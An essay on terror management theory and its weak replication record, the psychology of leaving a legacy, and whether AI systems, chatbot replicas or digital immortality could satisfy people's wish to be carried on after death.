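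The students were imagining money they would collect themselves, however, so the finding is not about legacy. Kelley and Schmeichel also point out that Griskevicius, Tybur, Delton and Robertson found the opposite effect. In that research, reading an article about violence and death made people more inclined to take a smaller sum immediately, especially if they had grown up poor. Kelley and Schmeichel suggest that thinking about one's own death might have a different effect from reading about a dangerous world. They also left out the usual delay, so their result concerns what people do while still thinking about death.

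### If people expect to survive in person

*Existential Approaches and Cognitive Behavior Therapy* presents literal and symbolic immortality as alternative defences against the fear of death. If they are alternatives, people who are confident of one should need the other less.

Dechesne and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Literal and Symbolic Immortality*. Participants read an essay arguing either for or against the existence of an afterlife, and some also received a death reminder. In one study, they then read a flattering description of their personality and rated its accuracy. The theory predicts that people who have thought about death will be more eager to believe flattery, because self-esteem makes them feel like valuable members of a culture that will outlast them. Death reminders raised the ratings, but only among people who had read the essay against an afterlife. Those who had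 read the essay for an afterlife apparently had less need to think well of themselves.

This result matters for any promise of survival through technology. Suppose a novelist hopes her books will outlive her, then becomes convinced that a computer will one day preserve her mind. If literal and symbolic immortality are substitutes, she should care less about her books. She should also care less about an AI system that would carry on her projects, since the AI would continue her work but would not be her. On this view, uploading one's mind and leaving the world to an AI heir meet the same need, so people who are enthusiastic about both must have some further reason to want an heir.

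The substitution can't be complete, though. Gaudí expected to go to heaven and still spent more than forty years working on a building. Many other believers write books and leave money to hospitals, perhaps because they want to help people or because their religion tells them to, and neither reason disappears when someone expects to live for ever. Dechesne and colleagues also measured how people responded to flattery, which is quite different from how much they wanted to leave something behind.

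### The replication record

In 2010, the evidence for the theory looked very strong. Burke, Martens and Faucher combined 277 experiments in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.35 between death reminders and the predicted responses, equivalent to a d of about 0.75. Few effects in social psychology are that large, and it is more than twice the effect that the legacy essay had on donations in Zaval and colleagues' experiment.

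The average experiment in the meta-analysis had only 87 participants. Small experiments can produce a misleading average if researchers publish mainly the ones that work. Suppose the true d is 0.37 and a hundred laboratories each test the effect with 28 people per group, roughly the average group size in this research. With groups that small, a result is statistically significant only if the observed d exceeds about 0.54. About 26 of the laboratories would get such a result. If only those laboratories published, the average published d would be about 0.7, nearly double the true effect and close to the one that Burke and colleagues found.

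If there were no effect at all, only two or three of the hundred laboratories would get a significant result in the predicted direction, but their results would still average more than 0.6. So the size of the published average is little guide to the true effect unless one also knows how many studies went unpublished.

One way around this problem is to run a large study and report it whatever the result. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) repeated a 1994 experiment by the theory's founders in 21 American laboratories, with more than 2,200 participants. The experiment used the classic design, with pro-American and anti-American essays. To test whether expert help makes replications more successful, the organisers randomly chose half of the laboratories to follow a protocol that the original authors had helped to develop. The other half worked from the published article and were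 not allowed to ask for advice.

The organisers had picked a finding they expected to be generally replicable. Neither set of laboratories replicated it. The published estimate of the overall effect was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

Defenders of the theory have made several replies. Before publication, at least one of the original authors said they would not have run the study when it took place, between September 2016 and May 2017, because Donald Trump was elected during that period. That worry is reasonable for an experiment on patriotism, but an effect that disappears during an election would be a poor basis for a general theory of human motivation.

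Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (a founder of the theory) replied in 2020 that Many Labs 4 had departed from its preregistered plan and might therefore have missed a real effect. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) repeated the analysis under many different choices about the data and the statistical assumptions, and found evidence against the effect under most of them.

Some critics of the theory nevertheless think that the effect is real. One laboratory, led by a researcher who has argued with terror management theorists for more than thirty years, reports finding it over a dozen times. Such reports deserve some weight, but the theory's supporters also had hundreds of successful studies, each run in a single laboratory, before anyone ran a large replication.

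Smaller replications have also failed. Sætrevik and Sjåstad describe two in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 Americans online. They measured patriotism and willingness to help others, which is closer to legacy. In *Are we truly special and unique*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) repeated an experiment in which death reminders had made people more favourable to an essay that described humans as distinct from animals. They found no such effect with 128 participants. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) report more failures in *Not so terrifying after all*.

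In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects* (2022), Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues tested whether death reminders work only when people have a particular value in mind, such as concern for the environment. They combined 64 results from experiments that varied both the death reminder and the social norm on participants' minds. The average effect was 0.34 before they corrected for publication bias and ranged from −0.36 to 0.15 afterwards, depending on the method. Two of the researchers, Burke and Fritsche, had earlier published findings that supported the theory, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of hostile outsiders.

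### What the recent analyses conclude

*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough review so far, examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. It used several methods of correcting for publication bias, which gave different results. Statistical models of which studies get published suggested an average correlation of about 0.18, half of Burke's estimate. A method that checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones suggested no effect, or even a slight effect opposite to the one predicted.

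Chen and colleagues also used a p-curve, which includes only significant results. If an effect doesn't exist, the significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If it does exist, more of them should be close to zero. They found some sign of a real effect across the studies, but the average power of the significant ones was only about 25%. This means that an exact repeat of one of these significant experiments, with the same number of new participants, should succeed about one time in four.

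Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects, but that most have too few participants and many individual findings may be spurious. They recommend that future replications assume a correlation of 0.18, use about 200 people per group and follow expert guidance strictly. An experiment with 200 people per group would detect an effect of that size about 95% of the time, compared with only about a quarter of the time with 28 per group. But a correlation of 0.18 is equivalent to a d of about 0.36, twice the upper limit of the Many Labs 4 estimate, so Chen and colleagues' estimate may still be too high, at least for the classic experiment.

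The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack judges the same data much more harshly in *R.I.P Terror Management* (Replication Index, 2025). He uses z-curve, a method he helped develop, to estimate what share of all the tests researchers ran, published or not, would have reached significance. His estimate is 11% (confidence interval 5% to 21%), not much higher than the 5% expected if none of the effects existed.

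If 11% of tests gave significant results, as estimated, up to about 43% of those results could be false. In that worst case, out of every 100 tests, 94 looked for an effect that didn't exist and the other 6 all succeeded. The 94 would produce nearly 5 false positives, for a total of about 11 significant results. At 5%, the lower end of the interval, all the significant results could be false. *An Average Power Primer* (2026) uses terror management research as an example of the same problem, and concludes that more than 800 significant results are not enough to rule out that all of them are false positives.

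Schimmack acknowledges that this doesn't mean they are all false. He also found 15 studies with evidence too strong for luck or selective reporting to explain, although he notes that calculation errors or fraud could produce such results too.

In a later post, *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, Schimmack claims that Chen and colleagues mistakenly entered F statistics as t statistics in the data they used to estimate the size of the effect. For a comparison of two groups, F is the square of t, so a t of 3 would be entered as 9. After correcting the mistake, he estimates that the average d is between 0.12 and 0.17, less than half of what Chen and colleagues recommend assuming. This is one critic's reanalysis, published on his own blog, and it needs checking. But his estimate, unlike theirs, is at least compatible with Many Labs 4.

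Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, present the result most favorable to the theory. In 22 laboratories in 11 countries, more than 3,400 students wrote about death or dental pain. Some then filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which could be completed as words about death. For example, SK _ _ L could become "skull" or "skill". Students who had written about death produced more death-related words, so the writing task does bring death to mind. But the difference was only 0.17 words per person, about one extra word for every six students.

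Students produced more death-related words when they did the task immediately than when they first read an article about a renovated hotel. According to the theory, people push thoughts of death away and the thoughts then return, so students should have produced more of these words after the delay. The word-search puzzle that Hu and colleagues used to strengthen the death reminder may have weakened it.

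Rife and colleagues suggest that a writing task may bring death to mind without making people defend their culture, or that the tasks are too weak to trigger this defence. Either explanation would also cast doubt on the experiments about children and future generations, which relied on similar reminders. Many Labs 4 did not test those outcomes, and death reminders might still affect the wish for a legacy even if they generally don't affect patriotism. But there are few legacy studies, and most are too small to make up for the weakness of the other evidence.

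### Does the wish depend on fear?

People may still want to outlast their deaths, but the evidence for that wish comes from other studies. Zaval and colleagues found it by asking people about leaving a mark on society, and the essay that raised donations in their experiment never mentioned dying. Adults can also score high on generativity for reasons unrelated to fear, such as enjoying the company of children or being proud of a craft.

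The claim that reminders of death cause the wish has much weaker support. A supporter of Becker could say that adults always know they are going to die, and that a few minutes of writing about death adds almost nothing to that knowledge. If so, neither the failed experiments nor the successful ones would be strong evidence about whether fear of death drives people over a lifetime. That defense would weaken Becker's own case, because the successful experiments were the main reason to prefer his theory to Lifton's milder view that people simply need a sense of continuity.

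Kelley and Schmeichel cite work by Florian and Mikulincer, who found that people with a stronger sense of symbolic immortality reported less anxiety about death and responded less defensively to reminders of it, for example by recommending less extreme punishments for wrongdoers. The link with anxiety is only a correlation, so a sense of living on might calm people, or calm people might find it easier to feel that they will live on.

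Religion gives a rough indication of how much comfort such beliefs provide, since many religions promise survival as well as remembrance. *The religious correlates of death anxiety* combined 202 results from 100 studies and found only a weak tendency for more religious people to fear death less. Of the 11 studies that tested for a curved relationship, 10 found some support for one, with moderately religious people more afraid than firm believers or firm unbelievers. If the promise of heaven makes so little difference on average, the thought of an AI system continuing one's work is unlikely to make much more.

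People who explain the appeal of an AI heir by fear of death therefore rely on the parts of Becker's theory with the least support. A simpler explanation is that the people who build these systems want their work to continue, as many architects and teachers do, whether or not they fear dying.

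## Could an AI satisfy the wish to be carried on?

People who want something of theirs to outlast them usually care who ends up with it, and some will give up money to get the right person. *The Role of Heritage Connection in Consumer Valuation* (Christensen and Shu, 2024) reports five studies of people selling heritage goods, items that connect their owner to a shared past, such as a family's or a university's. Sellers would accept less from a buyer who shared that connection than from one who did not, even though owning a thing normally makes people ask more for it. Neither sentimental value nor a general preference for one's own group explained the discount.

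In an interview with Matsuda dos Santos and Delen (2025), in *The Heritage Discount*, Shu gave an example. If Christensen were selling her teacups, she would ask a higher price of a collector who cared nothing for their past than of a buyer who wanted to preserve their story. The difference is how much money she would give up for a better heir. A museum's AI system could tell visitors the story of the teacups for as long as the museum ran it. Whether she would offer the museum the lower price for that depends on what owners want from an heir.

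### What people want from an heir

Many people have to choose heirs for their belongings when they move to a smaller home. Marx, Solomon and Miller (2004), in *Gift Wrapping Ourselves*, interviewed 54 people aged 50 to 90 who had done this, and described the process as an exchange of cherished possessions for lasting appreciation. The exchange often went wrong because giver and receiver disagreed about what an object meant, so Marx and colleagues advised givers to tell the stories behind their things. Price, Arnould and Curasi (2000), in *Older Consumers' Disposition of Special Possessions*, connected such decisions with older people's awareness that they will die.

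People take much less care over who gets most of their belongings. Ekerdt, Luborsky and Lysack's *Safe passage of goods and self during residential relocation in later life* (2011) analysed the accounts of 75 American households that had downsized and found only scattered stories of people carefully placing a special object. More often, people offered things to whoever would take them and were content to think that the new owners appreciated them. Few tried to pass on something of themselves. So people may care who inherits a few of their things and mind less about the rest, which leaves some room for an unconventional heir.

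People also care more about passing on their values than their possessions. Hunter and Rowles (2005), in *Leaving a legacy*, interviewed 14 adults aged 31 to 94 and sorted what they hoped to leave into biological, material and values legacies. Most mentioned all three, and they thought values mattered most. Meuser, Mthembu and colleagues (2019), in *Legacy Beliefs Across Generations*, used this typology to interview parents and their adult children, and had to extend it to cover legacies such as a professor's books and traits like a sarcastic style or an explosive temper. The right-hand column of the table adds what an AI system could do with each kind.

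| Legacy | Examples | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Genes, health, the body's appearance | Keep a record of it |
| Material | Heirlooms, possessions, books, family stories | Catalogue the objects and retell the stories |
| Values | Personal, cultural, religious and political convictions | State them, teach them and act in line with them |
| Personality | Humour, temper | Imitate it |

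An AI therefore has the best chance of receiving the kind of legacy that people rated highest. But receiving a legacy is only part of being an heir. These studies and the research on generativity suggest that people want an heir to last, to continue their values or projects recognisably, and to remember them or at least give them credit. They also want an heir that they can care for and benefit, that they have helped to form, and that is worth leaving things to.

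Hardly anyone will want all of this equally. Someone who only wants to make a difference does not need credit, and someone who only wants fame does not need the heir to benefit, so an AI could satisfy one founder completely and another not at all.

### Heirs outside the family

People don't need children of their own to be generative. *Social aspects of childlessness experiences in midlife and late adulthood*, a review, describes American women without children who mentored younger people and took on surrogate roles, and British men who had wanted children but never had them and became "fictive grandfathers" to people they knew. Parents may also think of other heirs. When Meuser and colleagues asked one parent to define legacy, the parent first mentioned students, whom they had tried to turn into "well-grounded professionals", and then their children.

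Kotre's technical and cultural types of generativity don't require a blood tie, which supports the idea of an AI heir. If a carpenter's heir can be an apprentice from another family, lack of kinship can't be the reason to rule out a machine.

Kinship still matters to many people, though. *Needs, Experiences, and Hopes for Aging Futures among Older Adults*, a small Israeli interview study, includes a gay man called Benny, who had a partner and a non-biological child. He gave his lack of a biological child as a reason for wanting to leave something else behind. Having children doesn't always satisfy that wish, however. Raphael, who had become a father through surrogacy, still wanted to write books. *Development of Scales for Generative Concern and Generative Acts Among Older Singaporeans* (Malhotra, Maulod and colleagues, 2020) found in focus groups with 103 older people that generativity centred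 strongly on the family. Americans and Singaporeans may therefore differ in how easily they accept an heir from outside the family.

All the heirs in these studies were also human. Even an apprentice who isn't the carpenter's child grew up among people and will one day need an heir himself. Apprentices are therefore much more like grandchildren than software is like apprentices.

### Lasting, and staying faithful

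An AI system has an advantage in preserving things because engineers can copy its files exactly, whereas a grandmother's recipe changes a little with every cook. But the files do nothing unless somebody pays for computers and electricity, and developers tend to withdraw a model after a few years and replace it. An AI heir would therefore probably be a series of systems, and what survived would depend on how much each one took over from the last.

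If four human generations cover a century and each keeps 80% of the values it received, about 41% would be left at the end. If developers replaced an AI system every year, there would be a hundred handovers in that century, and each would have to preserve about 99.1% of the values to match that result. At 95% per handover, less than 1% would survive. Nobody can really measure values in percentages, but the example shows why frequent replacement matters. Keeping one system unchanged for a century would avoid the problem, but that system might cope badly with circumstances its makers never imagined.

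Human heirs are not very faithful either. Meuser and colleagues interviewed 14 parents and their adult children separately about the parent's legacy, and asked them to predict, on a scale from 1 to 7, how closely their answers would match. Parents predicted 5.4 on average and children 5.0. But the pairs gave far more examples that only one person mentioned than examples that both did, and half the pairs did not agree on a single material legacy. These were close families who had volunteered to discuss the subject, so other families might do worse. It would be unfair to reject an AI for a degree of unfaithfulness that people tolerate or never notice in their own children.

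The parents' optimism also shows that people can feel they will live on without actually having an effect. A father who believes that his daughter shares his politics may feel all his life that he will continue through her, even if she votes the other way. His mistaken belief can sustain symbolic immortality, which is a feeling, but the impact motive is a wish to have a real effect, and the belief only hides that this wish has failed. An AI that spoke fluently about someone's convictions could easily produce the feeling while doing nothing to carry the convictions on.

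An AI might also carry on a project without valuing it. Suppose machines finish the Sagrada Família, clean its windows and play recorded masses long after the last worshipper has died. This might satisfy someone who wanted the building completed, but Gaudí was building a church, and the machines would be maintaining it for nobody. A system of meaning seems to survive only if it means something to whoever receives it, unlike a skill, which survives as long as something performs it well.

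A defender of AI heirs could reply that valuing a thing consists of reliably protecting it, adapting it sensibly and giving up other things for its sake. On that view, a sufficiently capable AI could value the church whether or not it felt anything. The heritage discount doesn't settle whether this view is right. Shu thinks the seller wants a buyer who respects the teacup's past, but a seller can't watch over the cup after the sale, so the buyer's respect may matter only as a sign of what the buyer will do. One test is whether the seller would give the same discount to an indifferent buyer who made a legally binding promise to preserve the cup and its story. If so, the seller cares about conduct. If the seller would still charge that buyer more, the seller cares about the attitude itself and would be harder to satisfy with a machine.

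### Who would remember

Machines seem especially good at remembering. An article in Generations for "Solo Agers", older people without close family to rely on, includes the question "How soon will my name be spoken for the very last time?" For most people the answer is within a century. An AI system could keep saying a name correctly, along with the person's dates, for as long as the system ran.

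Benny hoped that "someone, in a few years' time" would look him up on Google Scholar and find his articles. Google Scholar can list an article indefinitely, but he was hoping for a person who would look. An AI that read the articles and used their arguments would be more like a reader than a search index is. Still, a man who wants somebody to be interested in him would have to believe that the AI was interested, or decide that he didn't mind if it wasn't.

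Dying people's choices are more direct evidence. In dignity therapy, a therapist interviews a terminally ill patient about the most important parts of the patient's life and edits the conversation into a "generativity document" for the patient to leave to others. Testoni, Baroni and colleagues (2020), in *The Sense of Dignity at the End of Life*, gave the therapy to seven patients in Italy and let them add family photographs. Six patients left the document to relatives, and one of them, a man with no children, also left it to a family friend. The seventh, a 79-year-old with two children, kept it for himself. All 155 photographs showed the patients with the people closest to them.

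Nobody offered these patients an archive or an AI as a recipient, so the study can't show that they would have refused one. But they all wanted particular people to have the document, rather than posterity in general, and an AI's only role in that relationship is to store the text. AI replicas of a particular dead person raise different questions, because the AI stands in for the giver.

Not everyone needs to be remembered. An engineer who helps train a model may be pleased that millions of people use it, even if they don't know her name. AI models suit the impact motive much better than the reputation motive, because training blends the work of countless people and keeps little track of who contributed what. People whose writing influenced a model usually could not find out how, let alone receive credit.

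### Caring, and being needed

The caring side of generativity needs somebody to care for, so an AI with no welfare of its own could at most be a trustee for others. If some future AI did have welfare, this limit would disappear, and its makers would have duties towards it much like a parent's.

People care for things that can't feel, such as gardens and old boats, and the care can be patient and self-denying. Someone who spends years correcting a model's mistakes may well feel like a teacher. Such care may get no response, since a boat doesn't grow up and surprise its owner, but an AI might.

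The recipient's response appears to matter, at least to how satisfying generativity is. Scott, Nadorff and colleagues (2020), in *Respect Your Elders*, surveyed American grandparents who were raising their grandchildren. The link between the grandparents' generativity and life satisfaction depended on how much respect they thought the grandchild showed them. The review *Understanding and Addressing Older Adults' Loneliness* describes a Japanese study that followed older people over time and found that those who felt respected by the young were more motivated to be generative.

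*The lived experience of well-being in retirement*, however, describes retirees who wanted to leave a lasting mark on their grandchildren, and whose wish to leave a legacy did not seem to depend on what younger people thought of them. These results are compatible if appreciation has a stronger effect on how rewarding it is to give than on the wish to leave something behind.

Developers can train an AI to thank everyone warmly, but if everyone gets thanked, a giver learns little about whether the gift was any good. A grandson who thanks his grandmother could have stayed silent, and a teenager's respect is valuable partly because it is hard to get. Some people will still enjoy the AI's thanks, and experience suggests that many of them won't ask where the thanks came from.

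AI could also make it harder to be generative towards humans. For example, an experienced cabinetmaker might have apprentices who bring her a dozen questions a day. If her firm installs an AI assistant trained partly on videos of her work, the apprentices might ask the assistant instead. Her methods would reach more people, but her apprentices would no longer need her. By McAdams's account, the assistant would satisfy the agentic side of her inner desire, which is to have an impact, but not the communal side, which is to be needed.

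The review on loneliness suggests that older people may become lonely if they cannot contribute to others in the way they expect to. This hypothesis was not formed with AI in mind, but if it is right, the cabinetmaker could be worse off even though her legacy has grown. AI would also be serving the generativity of the people who build it partly by reducing everybody else's. The size of the effect would depend on what firms do with the time AI frees. A firm that gave the cabinetmaker an afternoon a week to work beside her apprentices might leave her more needed than before.

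### Having helped to form it

The parents in Meuser and colleagues' study talked about the effect they had had on their children, and rarely mentioned the children themselves as a legacy. One spoke of traits that a daughter had acquired "just by living with us", and another of habits that people around him had noticed and come to expect. This kind of influence comes from long contact and example, so adoptive parents can have it without a genetic link to their children.

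The engineers who train an AI system can make a similar claim, since they choose what it learns from and correct what it does. For other people, the claim is weaker. If someone publishes a million words in her lifetime, and all of them are among the ten trillion words used to train a model, her share of the training text is one ten-millionth. That is about the share of a person's genes expected to come from a single ancestor 23 generations back, and some people are very proud of ancestors that distant.

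Ancestry may also be a good comparison because people who identify with a nation's past rarely suppose that they personally shaped it. A person could similarly feel that humanity as a whole formed an AI that learned from its books. The heritage discount likewise requires only that the buyer and seller share a past. An AI trained on human writing has an unusual connection to the human past. Whether people see it as the kind of connection that makes a stranger feel like family is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a programmer in San Francisco and a fisherman in Galicia.

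### An heir worth leaving things to

Most people would not leave a family house to someone who intended to destroy it. They also want the heir to deserve the legacy, and Ekerdt and colleagues note that people sometimes avoid giving a possession to the obvious recipient because they fear he won't value it. Just as an owner who thinks badly of his children may be drawn to an heir from outside the family, a person who thinks badly of humanity may be drawn to a machine.

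Erikson thought generativity needed a "belief in the species." Someone who welcomes the replacement of humans because he has decided they are cruel or stupid has lost the belief that should make him want to provide for posterity. It's also unclear why he would want an AI to carry on the culture those humans made.

Other views of AI as an heir avoid this problem. A person might admire science and music, fear that humans will destroy themselves, and want something to keep both going if they do. Such a person believes in the human enterprise but doubts that humans will survive. Someone might also hope that an AI would pass on the best of the culture and leave out the cruelty, as Kotre's intergenerational buffers refuse to pass on the abuse they suffered. The buffers, however, do this for the sake of a child. An AI that learned from the human record would also have to unlearn a good deal of it,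 and somebody would have to choose which parts.

People who want AI to take over from humanity would also be passing over humanity's children, whereas a childless widow who leaves her money to a foundation has no children to pass over. An AI might still be a reasonable heir if no humans remained to inherit anything.

### What an AI heir would be worth: an invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how much of a founder's hopes would be left in that case. Suppose a project is worth 100 to its founder as long as people continue it. If humanity ends and nothing takes over, she loses all 100. Now suppose an AI has a 0.5 probability of continuing the project, and she values continuation by an AI half as much as continuation by people. The chance that the AI continues it is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 to her, so her expected loss falls from 100 to 75.

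The weight of one half stands for everything discussed above. A founder who mainly wants the work done might set it close to 1, and one who wants the work to mean something to somebody might set it at 0. The weight could even be negative, since a priest might prefer that his liturgy die out than have machines recite it to empty pews forever.

| Weight the founder gives to the AI | Loss if the AI has a 50% chance of continuing | Loss if the AI is certain to continue |
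|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 125 | 150 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 87.5 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |

Better engineering can raise the probability but not the weight it is multiplied by. For the founder with a weight of 0, a perfectly reliable AI is no better than none, and for the priest it is worse than none. The weight also depends on the project. A children's hospital has no purpose without children, so its founder should put the weight at 0 however highly she thinks of AI, while a mathematician who wants a theorem proved might reasonably choose a much higher weight.

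The legacy experiments used human recipients, so they give no estimate of the weight, but researchers could get one by adapting the heritage discount. Suppose an owner asks $100 for a set of letters from an indifferent collector, $60 from a relative who will keep telling their story, and $90 from an archive where an AI will tell it. The discount is $40 for the relative and $10 for the archive, which suggests a weight of about 0.25. Using real sales would make it costly for owners to exaggerate. But the archive's visitors would be human, so the experiment would measure how people value an AI as a trustee for other people. The weight they give to an AI with no people left could be far lower.

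The arithmetic also assumes that AI has no effect on whether humanity ends. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 1% without advanced AI and 5% with it. Without AI, the founder's expected loss is 1% of 100, or 1. With an AI heir that reduces her loss to 75, it is 5% of 75, or 3.75. For her to break even, the probability of a successor multiplied by its weight would have to reach 0.8, so even a successor that was certain to exist would need a weight of 0.8. This ignores any good that AI might do while people are still around, but it shows that an heir is a poor consolation if creating it makes extinction much more likely.

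### Reproduction protects against death but not extinction

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use an economic model that treats descendants as a kind of insurance to study how the risks of death and human extinction affect how much people value the future. Each year, a person dies with probability *m*, and humanity ends with probability *M*. In each case, the model gives a discount factor, which is how much a benefit next year counts compared with the same benefit this year.

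For a selfish person, the factor is (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), because she enjoys next year's benefit only if both she and humanity survive. A person who cares about her whole dynasty multiplies this by (1 + *b*), where *b* is the birth rate, because new members replace those who die. If births exactly balance deaths, (1 − *m*)(1 + *b*) equals 1, and the factor is 1 − *M*. Her own mortality drops out because her descendants will enjoy what she doesn't, so only the risk of extinction lowers the factor.

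Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version, in which a child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so one child for each death only partly makes up for the loss. With a constant population, the factor is (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)^(1 − *α*), where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when more of the genetic code is lost in reproduction.

Suppose that *m* is 2%, *M* is 0.1% and *α* is 0.5. A benefit fifty years away would then count for 35% of its present value to the selfish person, 57% to the genetic lineage and 95% to the dynasty. If *M* rose to 1%, the dynasty's figure would fall to 61%, and having more children wouldn't help, since extinction would kill them too.

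An AI heir would insure against human extinction, which children can't do. The model leaves this out because consumption stops when humanity does, but it is easy to add. Using the founder's numbers, a benefit that arrives after extinction would count for a quarter of its value. At *M* = 1%, there is a 61% chance that humanity lasts fifty years and a 39% chance that it doesn't, so a benefit arriving then would count for about 70% of its value overall. This weight of a quarter plays much the same role as *α* in the genetic version. Biology gives some idea of how much a child inherits, but nothing comparable determines the weight for an AI.

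In Growiec and Prettner's model, paradoxically, the more likely people think extinction is, the less they value the future and the less they will spend on preventing extinction. Suppose a dynasty receives a benefit of 1 every year until humanity ends, and has no other reason to discount the future. The expected total is 1/*M*, where *M* is the annual probability of extinction. Lowering *M* from 1% to 0.9% raises the total from 100 to 111, but lowering it from 2% to 1.9% adds less than 3.

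This result depends heavily on the assumption that the annual risk never changes. If humanity faces one dangerous period and is safe afterwards, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth the same whether the danger is large or small, and the paradox disappears. Growiec and Prettner also make an exception for cases where people are convinced that a particular measure will work.

Adding an AI heir gives the founder less reason to prevent extinction, so it doesn't weaken the paradox, even though it makes her more patient. Because a quarter of each future benefit would survive the end of humanity anyway, any reduction in *M* is worth exactly three-quarters of what it was before. A founder who gave the AI full weight and was certain that it would continue her project would have no reason to prevent extinction for the project's sake, though she would still have every other reason, such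 as not wanting everyone to die.

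## Do people already use AI to outlive themselves?

Some people hope to carry on through AI after they die. Some want to leave a replica, a chatbot or avatar that talks the way they did. Others have drafted instructions for an agent, a program that would go on spending their money and looking after their affairs. And some writers now publish partly for AI models, hoping the models will absorb their ideas.

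People can want different things from the same technology. A man who expects to wake up inside a computer wants literal survival. A woman who wants her grandchildren to chat with her avatar wants to be remembered, and a writer who wants models to repeat his arguments, with or without his name, wants influence. Only remembrance and influence are forms of symbolic immortality. Dechesne and colleagues' results suggest that symbolic immortality may matter less to people who expect literal survival.

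Most of the evidence about replicas and agents comes from people who were only imagining them. The writers have actually started.

### Leaving a replica

Bereaved people have already made replicas of the dead. After a friend died in a traffic accident, Eugenia Kuyda fed their saved conversations into an AI system to create a chatbot version of the friend (Karpus and Strasser, *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, 2025). The replica reflects Kuyda's wishes rather than her friend's, since the friend had no say in it.

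For *"AI Afterlife" as Digital Legacy*, Lei, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged from their twenties to their seventies, to find out what people might want for themselves. All had come close to death, lost someone or thought hard about dying. None had made a replica, and the interviewers found them largely through personal contacts and social media groups. The interviews can therefore show what kinds of hopes and fears people have, but not how common they are.

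Eight of the eighteen saw a replica as a way to extend their life or their values. Two of them said, "As long as I am remembered, my life continues." This is symbolic immortality in Lifton's sense, because they counted being remembered as a way of living, though it sounds like a claim to literal survival. A man in his seventies who had kept a diary since his twenties hoped a replica would retell his experiences to his children. Others wanted theirs to teach cooking, settle family disputes or help look after grandchildren. A business owner whose father had died in an accident when she was young said her memories of him had faded, and she wanted to spare later generations that regret.

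Seven others were more reserved. A factory worker in her sixties compared her life to a candle that goes out at death. A lecturer asked what her biological life would mean if an AI went on displaying her value after she died, and a doctor feared his children would cherish him less while he was alive.

Nine people thought that talking to a replica could keep relatives from getting over their grief, including three who had also hoped that a replica would ease it. A manager in his fifties predicted that families would feel guilty about neglecting the replica. He added that if replicas became normal, other people might judge a family's respect for its dead by how often it used one. Participants also worried that criminals would use their replicas for fraud, or that the replicas would damage their reputations or become uncontrollable.

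Several wanted replicas that were edited versions of themselves. A student planned to leave out her bad temper so that her replica would get along better with her family than she did. A woman who wanted a replica to keep her son company would let him reject any update he found distasteful. An edited replica is a poor way to survive literally, because someone who woke up with a different temperament would have reason to doubt that they were the same person. It works much better for preserving a reputation or, in the mother's case, for looking after her son.

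Americans seem to dislike the idea of leaving behind an AI version of themselves. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 American adults to rate a selection from 100 uses of AI on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). About 70 people rated each use. "Creating an AI version of yourself to interact with others after death" scored 2.42. Only 19 of the 100 uses scored lower, including letting AI launch nuclear weapons and having a romantic relationship with a robot.

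Raters also marked which of five qualities applied to each use, and 92% called the posthumous replica unnatural. Only 30% called it risky, 30% called it dishonest and 20% thought it would benefit anyone. Eriksson and colleagues estimated how much each quality raises or lowers the acceptability of personal uses of AI. Their formula predicts a score of about 2.3 for the replica, close to its actual score, with unnaturalness lowering it by about 1.5 points. If nobody had found the replica unnatural, the predicted score would be about 3.8, still just below the neutral score of 4, because so few people saw a benefit in it.

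People can find something unacceptable in general and still want it for themselves, though hardly any of these raters had experience with replicas. The discomfort may fade with experience, since people with more experience of a given use of AI tended to find it more acceptable. But perhaps only people who already approved of a use had tried it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett chose not to leave behind an AI replica of himself. Karpus and Strasser describe how he let Strasser and her colleagues train a version of the language model GPT-3 on his writings. Philosophers found it difficult to tell the model's answers from Dennett's own, and people without training in philosophy did no better than chance. But Dennett, who had suggested that such replicas are counterfeits of people, agreed with the researchers that the model would not outlive him, and the researchers deleted it after his death.

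### Surviving inside a computer

Whether a replica could ever be the person is a harder question. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is that the copy's memories, beliefs and character are connected with the traveller's. These connections come in degrees. If the machine makes a small mistake and the copy prefers a different flavour of ice cream, hardly anyone will mind. If an astrophysicist comes out believing that the earth is flat, people may doubt that she has survived.

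Karpus and Strasser adopt this view and suggest that a replica could be an extension of a person without being identical to them. If so, literal survival might also come in degrees. A chatbot trained on someone's published books would have few of the connections Parfit had in mind, while a perfect copy of the brain would have nearly all of them. But people's motives depend on what they expect to happen to them, even if they are wrong.

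Mou and colleagues asked 462 people in China about the more ambitious technology, "digital life", in which a computer system preserves a person's consciousness and memories so that the person continues to exist. Participants read a description of it and rated it on nine scales, such as useless to useful. They were 24 years old on average, and nearly three-quarters had a university degree. Mou and colleagues sorted them into three groups by how often they used chatbots, virtual humans, video games and virtual or augmented reality.

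| | Broad users | Gaming-focused users | Low users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 89 | 205 | 168 |
| Acceptance of digital immortality (1 to 7) | 5.14 | 4.47 | 4.28 |
| Fear of death (1 to 7) | 3.84 | 3.78 | 3.63 |
| Atheists | 54% | 71% | 65% |

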